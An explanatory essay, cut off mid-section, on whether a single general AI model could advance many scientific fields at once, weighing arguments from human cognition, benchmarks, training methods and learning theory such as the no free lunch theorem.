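# Whether one general AI system would advance many scientific fields at once or only narrow ones

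## What the question asks and what a reader needs to know first

Artificial intelligence systems now do part of the work of scientists. They prove theorems, predict the shapes of proteins and run data analyses that a doctoral student would otherwise do. Researchers disagree about how easily ability in one science carries over to others. If an AI matched the best researchers in one hard science, such as theoretical physics, it might match the best chemists and cell biologists within months, or its developers might have to build up its ability in each science separately, with new data and perhaps a new system each time.

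People who expect progress to spread quickly across fields often point out that humans do every science with one kind of brain. Those who expect progress field by field put more weight on specialised systems, whose makers choose the data, design and training goal for a single field or task. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein structure, is the best known. AI companies have taken different approaches. In The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argues that the best model for any one task will be one that can handle all tasks. DeepMind has done well with specialised models, though its "co-scientist" runs many copies of Gemini, a general-purpose model, to propose and refine hypotheses.

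The answer matters partly because it affects who can do this kind of science. Héloïse Stevance, a physicist at Oxford, told The Economist that she trained a supernova detector on a laptop with 15,000 examples. Only a few very rich companies can afford to train a leading general-purpose model. *Can a single AI model advance any field of science?* (Lawrence, 2025) leaves the question in its title open. Lawrence, a statistician, runs an AI project of about 100 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The project set out to learn, among other things, whether one model can work across disciplines.

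### Four claims

Arguments on this subject tend to run four claims together, and people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

The **one-method claim** is that the same learning technique works in many scientific fields, even if each field needs its own trained model. One example is the transformer, a type of neural network that calculates how relevant the items in a sequence are to one another. It came out of research on translating between languages. Google researchers then applied it to images by cutting them into patches and treating the ordered patches as a sequence. Lawrence recounts that a Microsoft team used the same idea in 2023 to predict climate from simulations and observations. Each team had to train a new model, although the technique was the same.

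The stronger **one-model claim** is that a single trained model is competent in many scientific fields. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) relays the company's claims that the model solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity and rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. The company also says the model developed a method for predicting the protein shells of the viruses that carry gene therapies, and that the method modelled 28 of 34 shells accurately. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but even if they are greatly overstated, they cover physics, mathematics and structural biology.

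The **carry-over claim** is that getting better at some fields makes a model better at fields it was not trained on. Transfer is the technical term for a change in performance on one task caused by training on another, and it is negative when performance falls. The Economist describes preliminary work led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on questions and answers about protein folding. The model also improved at spatial, graph, scientific and general reasoning.

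The last claim, the **simultaneous-advance claim**, is that a broadly competent AI produces real advances in many fields at about the same time. In autumn 2026, according to The Economist, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics and then published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a day, while Anthropic announced a possible successor to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. This is only a partial example, because it covers two fields and involves two companies' models. A convincing case would need one model, or close relatives of it, to produce results in many sciences, and specialists in each to accept them.

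### How one claim can hold while the next fails

A laboratory could train one transformer on weather records and another on protein sequences and do very well with both. The one-method claim would hold, but the weather model would still be no use to a biochemist. Lawrence's own work with older tools followed the same pattern. In 2006 he joined a team that had spent a year on a supercomputer simulating 37 possible universes, and he built an emulator, a statistical program that predicts what further simulations would give. He went on to apply emulators to materials, power grids and space junk, but each emulator covered only the simulation it had learned from.

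Suppose one model is competent in twenty sciences because its developer paid for training material in all twenty. It would then be true that one model can cover many sciences, but the model might still start from nothing in a twenty-first, which would mean its skills don't carry over to new fields. The Economist raises a similar worry that training a model to a world-leading level in mathematics need not make it more competent elsewhere, and may make its abilities more jagged, meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder.

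Even if carry-over is strong, advances could arrive at very different speeds. A computer can check a formal proof, but a drug has to go through trials. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that DeepMind spun out, has 17 candidate molecules under development. However good its software is, pharmaceutical companies still have to turn those molecules into medicines.

The four claims do not strictly build on one another, though. A developer with enough money could train one model on each science separately and get advances in all of them without any carry-over between them. A group of specialised systems might also advance many sciences in the same few years. That would matter a great deal, but it would not support the simultaneous-advance claim, which concerns one broadly competent AI.

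### How developers train a model

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data and intended for any task. The main kind today is the large language model, a neural network that typically has hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those numbers little by little so that the model does better at some measured goal.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It assigns a probability to each candidate based on the tokens so far, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the penalty −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 if that probability was 1% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. The same method can be applied to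 data other than language. The climate model that Lawrence describes, for example, predicts later states of a simulation from the current one in much the same way.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining. One form is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Lawrence's project at Los Alamos pretrains a model on large and varied scientific data, then adapts it to particular problems. Its pilots cover new therapeutics, how materials fracture, and systems in which several kinds of physics interact.

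In another form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, an automatic check marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes whatever led to right answers more likely. No human has to show the model how to reach the answer, but somebody has to supply the check. Mathematics suits the technique unusually well because software can verify a formal proof. The Economist mentions speculation that OpenAI's batch of mathematics papers was a by-product of such a training run. Developers cannot run the same loop nearly as fast where only a slow experiment can settle whether an answer is right, so a method that is general in principle can still favour some sciences over others.

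### Models and systems

A trained model takes an input and produces an output. Researchers usually use a system, meaning a model together with software that lets it run code, search files, call a proof checker or hand work to other copies of itself. This software, often called a harness, can change results greatly. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the same model scored 12.8% on a coding test in a harness called mini-SWE and 39.0% in Google's own harness, Antigravity.

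How much credit a model should get for a discovery depends partly on the system it was used in. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which AI solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of them unsolved for 56 years. The system paired language models with Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Ecology, for example, has no counterpart to Lean, so we can't infer from those nine proofs how the same language models would perform there. The work on Fermat's Last Theorem also came from a system, in which about 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 worked for 30 hours.

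### Competence in a field and advancing it

Being good at a science can mean several things, and test scores mostly measure the easier ones.

A model may answer questions whose answers are already known. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measures this with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. In October Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, scoring 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions. The company also uses CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions. It removed the 30 questions that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Opus 5.5 scored 61%, although Opus 5.5 scored higher on the company's overall index.

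Tests made up of research tasks come closer to a scientist's daily work. Terminal-Bench, a project that builds tests for AI agents, released a science version in August 2026 with 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Practising researchers contributed the tasks, which the organisers selected from 920 proposals. They include fitting models, reconstructing images, calibrating sensors and proving theorems, and automatic tests grade the results. The best score at release was 30%, for Claude Opus 5. By late October, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 63%. Some of that increase may come from different agent software, since each score depends on both the model and the software it runs in, but the increase is probably too large for that to be the only cause. The ranking of models also varied by field in August. Opus 5 scored higher than both Claude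 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain except mathematics, where it scored lower than both.

Even a perfect score would leave much of a scientist's work untested. The Terminal-Bench team designed the tasks to cover laborious work that agents could take over, while people would still define the questions, form hypotheses, and interpret and validate the results.

Advancing a field means producing something new that survives the field's scrutiny. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. In it he claims to get finite answers from calculations that normally give infinities. IO+ reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and that Peter Woit, a well-known critic of hype in physics, called the affair a publicity stunt. The preprint is decent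 evidence that a general-purpose model can take part in research at this level, but it advances physics only if its argument holds up.

### The leading general-purpose models

At the start of December 2026, the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are nearly level. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable first and Astra second on an index of nine tests, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Google has since claimed third place, at 61, for Gemini 4 Neon. Fable leads only at its most expensive setting. One setting down, the top models tie at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* rightly cautions against reading much into gaps of a few points. In science, Fable is ahead on the CritPt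 physics questions and Astra on the Terminal-Bench research tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists, but those two results don't support so strong a claim. Anyone can use Fable, but it blocks high-risk biology requests, and researchers need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos, the version without those blocks. Anthropic's next model is some way off, since the company has moved the start of its pretraining from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

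### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence is relevant to all four claims. The general factor in the table is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

| Kind of evidence | Claims it can bear on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from human science | One method; one model, by analogy | Whether machines learn as people do |
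| Learning theory | One method; carry-over | How much the real sciences have in common |
| Correlations between test scores, including any general factor | One model; carry-over, weakly | Whether ability spread or developers paid for each field |
| Training experiments | Carry-over | Whether gains on tests reach real research |
| General and specialised systems on the same task | One model | Fields where nobody has run the comparison |
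| Record of discoveries | One model; simultaneous advance | Failures that nobody published |
| Publication data | Simultaneous advance | Whether AI use led to better science |
| Economic reasoning about bottlenecks | Simultaneous advance | How competent the models will become |

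## The argument from human science

The human brain evolved among people who hunted, gathered food and competed with their neighbours, but people now use it to work out how stars burn and to prove theorems about abstract structures. The argument is that if one kind of brain can do both without having evolved for either, a machine that can do one hard science may already have most of what it needs for the others.

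### The argument step by step

Rob Bensinger set out this reasoning in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Bensinger's main subject is the danger, but his first point is about science. It has four steps:

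1. Natural selection never favoured people for being good at astrophysics or at category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them.
2. People do both, and all the other sciences, with one kind of brain.
3. So the brain must have some ability, evolved for other purposes, that all the sciences draw on.
4. Engineers who want to automate everything that scientists do in one hard science will probably build that shared ability before they find a narrow system that can do the job without it.

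If all four steps hold, the first AI to match good scientists across all of one hard science would have the means to do the other sciences too.

Bensinger accepts that a narrow system of this kind is possible in principle, but he expects that engineers won't build one first. He also grants that a machine could have the mental abilities needed for every science and still fail at physics because, like many clever people, it had never learned any. His argument is therefore about how easily a machine could learn a second science. That makes it an argument for the carry-over claim and, given enough study material, for the one-model claim.

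He adds that having all the sciences at once is worth much more than the sum of what each is worth alone, because progress in one helps the others and one insight can lead to dozens more. He doesn't try to measure this, but examples are easy to find. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. A reader who knew both literatures could already have made the connection. The example supports Bensinger's view of what breadth is worth, but it doesn't show whether a machine will have that breadth.

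Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made similar arguments for years. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) he pointed out that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that the methods an optimisation process finds most easily for one problem tend to work on others too, giving the example that nobody could build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones.

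*General intelligence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, develops the car example and adds a contrasting one. Driving a red car and driving a blue one involve nearly the same mental work. Playing noughts and crosses and recognising pictures of cats have almost nothing in common, and a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly without being any closer to recognising cats. So the useful question about any two sciences is how much of the work they share. The page suggests that people tend to underestimate this. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would have thought that a smith and a ship's captain did quite different work, missing that both rely on fine motor control with constant correction. This example is a fair reason to be wary of intuition, but it doesn't show how much physics and cell biology share.

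Bensinger suggests that the shared part might be rules of thumb for choosing how to model a problem and which questions to pursue. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, considers only sequences of board positions. The physical world is far too complicated to simulate in full, so a scientist has to model it at several levels of detail, choose the level that suits the problem, and concentrate on the few questions that matter. Bensinger thinks the rules of thumb must be very general because the problems vary so much. This is plausible for choosing a level of detail, which chemists and astronomers both do all the time. It is less clear for choosing questions, because knowing which experiment is worth a year's work seems to come largely from experience in the field.

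### The order in which the sciences appeared

According to Bensinger, humans evolved abilities that "unlock all of these sciences at once". The sciences themselves arrived over more than two thousand years.

| Field | Early work | Work that gave the field its modern form |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | Babylonian records of the sky, from the 7th century BC or earlier | Copernicus, 1543; Kepler, 1609 |
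| Mechanics | Archimedes on levers and floating bodies, 3rd century BC | Galileo, 1638; Newton, 1687 |
| Chemistry | Metalworking and alchemy | Lavoisier, 1789; Dalton, 1808 |
| Biology | Aristotle on animals, 4th century BC | Cell theory, 1838–39; Darwin, 1859 |
| Genetics | Mendel's experiments with peas, published in 1866 | Rediscovery of Mendel, 1900; structure of DNA, 1953 |

Historians could dispute most of these dates, but no reasonable choice would put them close together. On this list, more than two centuries separate Newton's *Principia* from the rediscovery of Mendel. Bensinger's own examples, astrophysics and category theory, are recent. Astrophysics began around 1859, when Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen learned to identify chemical elements from the light they give off. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane published the founding paper of category theory in 1945.

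None of this refutes step 3, because an ability can be older than the fields that use it. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone kept astronomical records. Newton could probably have learned genetics if somebody had been able to teach him, but he had neither microscopes good enough to show chromosomes nor two centuries of other people's biology to build on.

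The dates of past advances are evidence against assuming that shared ability leads to simultaneous advance. For most of recorded history, the same kind of brain was available to every science, yet some sciences advanced quickly while others made little progress. A modern AI would start with today's instruments and libraries, so it wouldn't have to wait for the invention of the microscope, but it could still face similar delays in any field that lacks an instrument or concept it needs now.

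### What counts as a science

Steps 2 and 3 also face a selection effect. People call something a science once human minds have made progress on it. Any subjects our brains can't make progress on would have no departments or journals, and nobody would count them among the brain's failures. The physicist Arthur Eddington (1939), in *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, imagined a man who fishes with a two-inch net and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Someone who observes that the human brain can do every science may be making the same mistake.

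The linguist Noam Chomsky built a theory on this thought. In *Language and Problems of Knowledge* (1988) and elsewhere, he argued that people have a science-forming faculty, a part of our biology that makes some kinds of theory easy for us to reach and puts others out of reach. He thought we are lucky when the theories we can reach are true. Chomsky in effect accepts step 3, since he thinks one faculty lies behind all the sciences, but he considers that faculty peculiar to our species. A machine that learned in some other way might do well at some of our sciences and badly at others, because those sciences only had to be manageable for human minds.

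The selection effect weakens Bensinger's argument, but the range of sciences humans have developed is still surprising. The effect explains why the list of sciences has no failures on it, but not why the list is so long or why it includes subjects as remote from ordinary life as quantum mechanics, which physicists find deeply unintuitive but still use with great precision.

### Culture as a rival explanation

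The sciences may depend less on a special ability in each brain than on what people have learned from one another. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that humans outdo other animals mainly because they copy well and add small improvements, so that knowledge builds up over generations. No single person could have invented algebra, the telescope, the controlled experiment and the scientific journal, but once these existed, people in many fields could use them.

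Some of the best evidence comes from *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far ahead on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching somebody else. This pattern counts against the view that the human advantage is a general ability to reason about the world. But the children were very young, so the tests would have missed abilities that develop later.

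The historical dates fit the cultural account well. Between 10,000 BC and 1700 AD, the human brain hardly changed while shared knowledge changed enormously, so knowledge is the better explanation for the rise of the sciences. It can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn chemistry. A brain must also be able to absorb the culture, and human brains can apparently do so for any science.

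The cultural account gives some reason to expect that one AI system could advance many fields. A language model is trained mostly on the written part of human culture, and if the power of science lies largely in shared tools such as calculus and statistics, a model that has learned those tools can apply them widely. The account gives less reason to expect an AI to do well in fields where people pass on working knowledge at the laboratory bench and seldom write it down.

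### Individual scientists specialise

People cover all of science by dividing it among specialists. The economist Benjamin Jones attributes this specialization to what he calls the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it, so they train longer, learn a narrower area and rely more on colleagues who know other areas. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he looked for these effects in records of American patents. Per decade, the average age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years, team size grew by about 17%, and the chance that an inventor would change technical field from one patent to the next fell by about 6%.

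In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that Nobel laureates and notable inventors made their great achievements about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. For *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi counted the authors on millions of papers. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000.

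An astrophysicist and a geneticist have the same kind of brain, but each spent a decade or more training it on different material, and neither could do the other's job next month. In AI terms, one learning method produced two separately trained models. The human case is therefore direct evidence for the one-method claim but only indirect evidence for the one-model claim.

Some people do change fields. Francis Crick trained as a physicist, moved into biology in his early thirties, and worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson about six years later. His case fits Bensinger's picture, in which ability carries over between fields but knowledge doesn't. He was also exceptionally talented, and molecular biology was new then, so there was less of it to learn.

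The burden of knowledge does not obviously apply to machines, however, because Jones's explanation depends on short lives and slow reading. A model can train on the literature of every field at once, and a developer can copy it. If human specialisation comes from a shortage of time, an AI might combine fields in ways that no person has managed, and Swanson's kind of discovery could become routine. If it comes partly from fields requiring habits of thought that interfere with each other, more reading won't help as much. Jones's figures fit both explanations because they can't show how specialised people would be if they had far more time to study.

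### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects the idea that human intelligence is general. He called it "quite specialized" in a talk in Paris that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he later said on a podcast in December 2025 that the feeling of being general is "simply an illusion".

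Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, make the full case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution fitted humans to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we can't see our own blind spots. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can run a program that beats him easily. They argue that he seems good at chess only because we compare him with other people. LeCun's explanation on the podcast was that playing chess well depends on searching through huge numbers of possible moves, and human memory is too small for that.

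LeCun has also used the optic nerve to show how limited human learning is. The nerve has about a million fibres. If each one is either on or off, the eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A rule that sorts patterns into two groups can put each pattern in either group, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. The visual system could learn only a minuscule fraction of them.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in practice, but called brains "extremely general". He described the brain, and the large models that AI companies train, as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so Hassabis argued that brains and these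 models could in principle learn anything computable. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He found it remarkable that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

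The objection about the Turing machine is correct. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would also be one, and that tells us nothing about how quickly it could learn chemistry. The brain can learn only a sliver of the rules in LeCun's calculation, but this matters less than the calculation suggests. Nearly all of those rules are random assignments with no pattern, and no science uses them. The sciences are a small and orderly set of problems, so the brain could fail to learn almost all of LeCun's rules and still have one ability that is useful in every science.

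Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that people adapt well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address" also conflicts with Bensinger's first step, since people didn't evolve to do category theory. They could reply that humans are bad at category theory, as they are at chess, and that nobody noticed while there was nothing better to compare them with. OpenAI's mathematical results of autumn 2026 make that reply harder to dismiss. But the reply is about how good people are at the sciences, and Bensinger's argument requires only that one kind of brain can do them all to some useful standard.

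In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) raise a more damaging doubt about step 3. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are endless ways to list and weigh those goals, so no single number can capture this ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that one underlying capacity explains it. For instance, seeing shapes in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is far from clear that it draws on the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles.

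Bensinger could accept much of this. His phrase "whatever it is" could refer to a bundle of abilities, and *General intelligence* describes the human advantage as some unknown set of new algorithms, improvements to old ones and a bigger brain. But healthy adults all have roughly the same bundle because they share an evolutionary history. An AI might have the parts that matter for mathematics and lack the parts that matter for designing experiments, in which case its success in one science would be much weaker evidence that it would succeed in another.

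### Whether engineers will find the general ability first

Step 4 is a prediction about engineering, and Bensinger supports it with evolution, which produced general intelligence without anyone designing it. But natural selection never rewarded chemistry, so it had no way to produce a narrow chemist, and we can't learn from evolution whether a narrow chemist or a general intelligence is easier to build. Where selection did reward a particular task, it often produced a specialist, such as a bat that hunts by echolocation. Engineers have likewise produced specialists by rewarding systems for particular tasks. AlphaFold predicts protein structures superbly but can't read a paper, and the systems built for chess and Go are similarly narrow.

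Bensinger's prediction allows for such cases, because it covers only systems that can do *all* the work people do in a hard science. A working biologist reads, argues, repairs equipment, writes grant applications and decides what to do when an experiment fails. A machine that could do all of that would need language, planning and a good deal of common sense, most of which would be just as useful in geology. This seems a better reason to believe step 4 than anything in the history of evolution. It also limits the step's scope, because specialised systems could make most of the important discoveries in a field while people did the rest, and Bensinger's prediction would not apply. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with separate AI specialists for separate problems.

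Training might also produce something between a specialist and a generalist. *The bullseye framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues against predictions of AI catastrophe, points out that training removes the flaws that hurt performance in the field a system is trained for and may leave other flaws in place. Bobby Fischer, for example, played superb chess while believing wild conspiracy theories. An AI physicist could have equally serious faults that didn't affect its work in physics but would ruin its work in biology.

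### From brains to trained models

Human ability at astrophysics is surprising because our ancestors had no practice at it as they evolved. A large language model gets a great deal of practice, since its pretraining data includes textbooks and papers from every science. It could be competent in all of them even if what it learned in each had little in common. A model's competence across many sciences is therefore much weaker evidence of a shared ability than the same competence in humans.

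How much this weakens the analogy depends on which part of a model's history we compare with evolution. The analogy works quite well if we compare evolution with the design of the transformer, and a person's education with pretraining. The transformer's inventors were thinking about translation when they designed it, much as human brains did not evolve to do astrophysics, and in both cases the knowledge came later. But this version of the analogy supports only the one-method claim.

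The other possibility is to compare evolution with pretraining itself, since both produce a mind of some sort through a long process of trial and adjustment. Bensinger seems to lean this way, because he describes training as a search for a program that can reason. The analogy then fails at its first step, because evolution never tested our ancestors on astrophysics, whereas pretraining constantly tests a model on it.

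Bensinger would probably say that copying isn't enough for new science. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), he distinguishes repeating or slightly adjusting human insights from advancing the frontier efficiently, and he thinks the latter would be far harder with shallow pattern-matching. The AI results of autumn 2026 lend this some support, since a model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. But it may have learned the methods that the solution needed from thousands of similar problems in the same field, so a new theorem doesn't show that the same skill would work in biochemistry.

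Hassabis has proposed a test that withholds some human knowledge from a model's training. In the version reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, developers would train a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article about a later Wall Street Journal interview, gives a version with a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. Both versions would be hard tests of originality, but they would reveal little about breadth, because a model could pass by excelling only at physics. To test the carry-over claim, developers would have to leave one science out of the training data and measure how much faster a model learns it if it already knows the others.

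People can do this kind of learning on the job, and current models are poor at it. Hassabis pointed out in the same New Delhi talks that today's systems can't keep learning after release, and that brains need far less data than models do. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports a similar view from Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme. He said that the models' reasoning keeps getting more general, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Mathematical results since he spoke, in the spring of 2026, make his claim about breakthroughs look doubtful, but his claim about learning from experience matters more for the analogy. Crick could retrain himself when he moved from physics to biology, whereas a model today mostly depends on its developer to supply the data and run the training it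 needs to learn a new science in depth.

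## What learning theory says about general and specialised learners

Crick had to judge problems in biology that nobody had taught him to solve, and a trained model has to answer questions that were not in its training data. Learning theory studies when guesses about unseen cases can be better than chance. One of its results, the no free lunch theorem, is correct but proves much less than people often claim. It does not prove that no general learner can exist, or that each problem needs its own specialised method.

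### The no free lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the best-known version of the no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. It concerns learners that see some labelled examples and then have to label new ones. All learners do equally well on the new examples when their results are averaged over every possible way of labelling the examples. If the labels are yes and no, they are right half the time on average.

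Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each labelled yes or no. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions from inputs to labels. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. If A is yes and B is no, two of the eight functions fit, and C is yes in one and no in the other. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right for one function and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other three ways of labelling A and B, so every learner is right for four of the eight functions.

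Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit what a learner has seen. If there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible label to any particular unseen input. The paper also shows that experience with earlier problems does not change this, because the same count applies to the next problem when each whole problem is treated as one example. A learner therefore has to start with an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that favours some guesses over others when both fit the data.

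Many engineers took this as a reason to specialise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives the example of a model for molecules, where designers might build in the fact that rotating a molecule doesn't change what it is. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against any definition of general intelligence that covers every computable task. The theorem does count against such definitions, but it doesn't favour specialists. Averaged over all functions, a specialised learner is also right only half the time, and it does better only on problems that fit its assumptions. How well one learner could work across the sciences depends on whether their problems are similar enough for one set of assumptions to fit them all.

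### Why regularities change the picture

The theorem's average counts every function equally, and nearly all functions, like the rules in LeCun's calculation, are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs some data. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin flips must almost certainly be nearly as long as the list itself. The chance that a program can shorten a random string by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), or about two in a million when k is 20.

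Real data are much more compressible than that. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of tables and images, and on the image collections they could rule out random labelling with extremely high confidence. They then tested whether a network's bias towards simple patterns is useful outside the field the network was designed for. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. Engineers designed these networks for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, unlike neighbouring columns in a table. The networks still predicted well, and a general preference for simple patterns was enough to explain nearly all of their success.

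Language models are also biased towards simplicity. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a number sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, produced simple sequences more often than expected by chance.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a computer could also choose the learner for each problem. Suppose it tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples held back from training and kept the most accurate. With more than 99% probability, that model's accuracy on new examples of the same kind would be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on the 20,000.

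All this is good evidence for the one-method claim, but weaker evidence for the one-model claim, because the team trained a new network for each table. It also doesn't establish carry-over between sciences. The Kolmogorov complexity K(y) of some data y is the length of the shortest program that produces y, and K(y|x) is that length when the program can use x. Knowing x helps with y only if K(y|x) is well below K(y). Two sciences could both have short laws with almost nothing in common, and a learner that had mastered one would start the other nearly from scratch. The real sciences share calculus, statistics and much of physics, so learning one helps somewhat with another, but nobody can calculate how much, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* mentions a result closer to carry-over, in which a language model trained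 on text made forecasts of numerical time series that were competitive with those of purpose-built models.

What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this makes the choice of language part of the inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 that takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it takes 0 to 0, but a cubic formula, in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits the same three values and takes 0 to 9. In a language that had this cubic as a basic operation, the cubic would be the simple answer.

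Their solution is to measure simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. They analyse Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction by a large margin only if the predictor's code already contains information about the data that Solomonoff induction lacks. On this account, a specialist's advantage comes entirely from extra information, and a general learner with the same information would catch up.

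But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the proof ignores how much computation is needed. Real systems have limited memory, time and data. Goldblum and colleagues also concede that transformers do a bounded amount of computation for each input, which prevents them from running some simple algorithms that would generalise well. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on fundamental physics, adds that general designs succeed because their built-in biases happen to suit the problems people care about. A strong case for specialisation would therefore have to rest on limited resources or on a science with unusual structure, neither of which follows from the no free lunch theorem.

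### How learning one task can damage another

When one model learns two tasks, both tasks change the same parameters. Suppose a model with only two parameters is learning to predict protein structures and the weather. The step that would most improve its protein predictions is (1, 0), which raises the first parameter by one unit and leaves the second unchanged. The best step for its weather predictions is (−2, 1). Training on both tasks adds the two steps and moves the model by (−1, 1).

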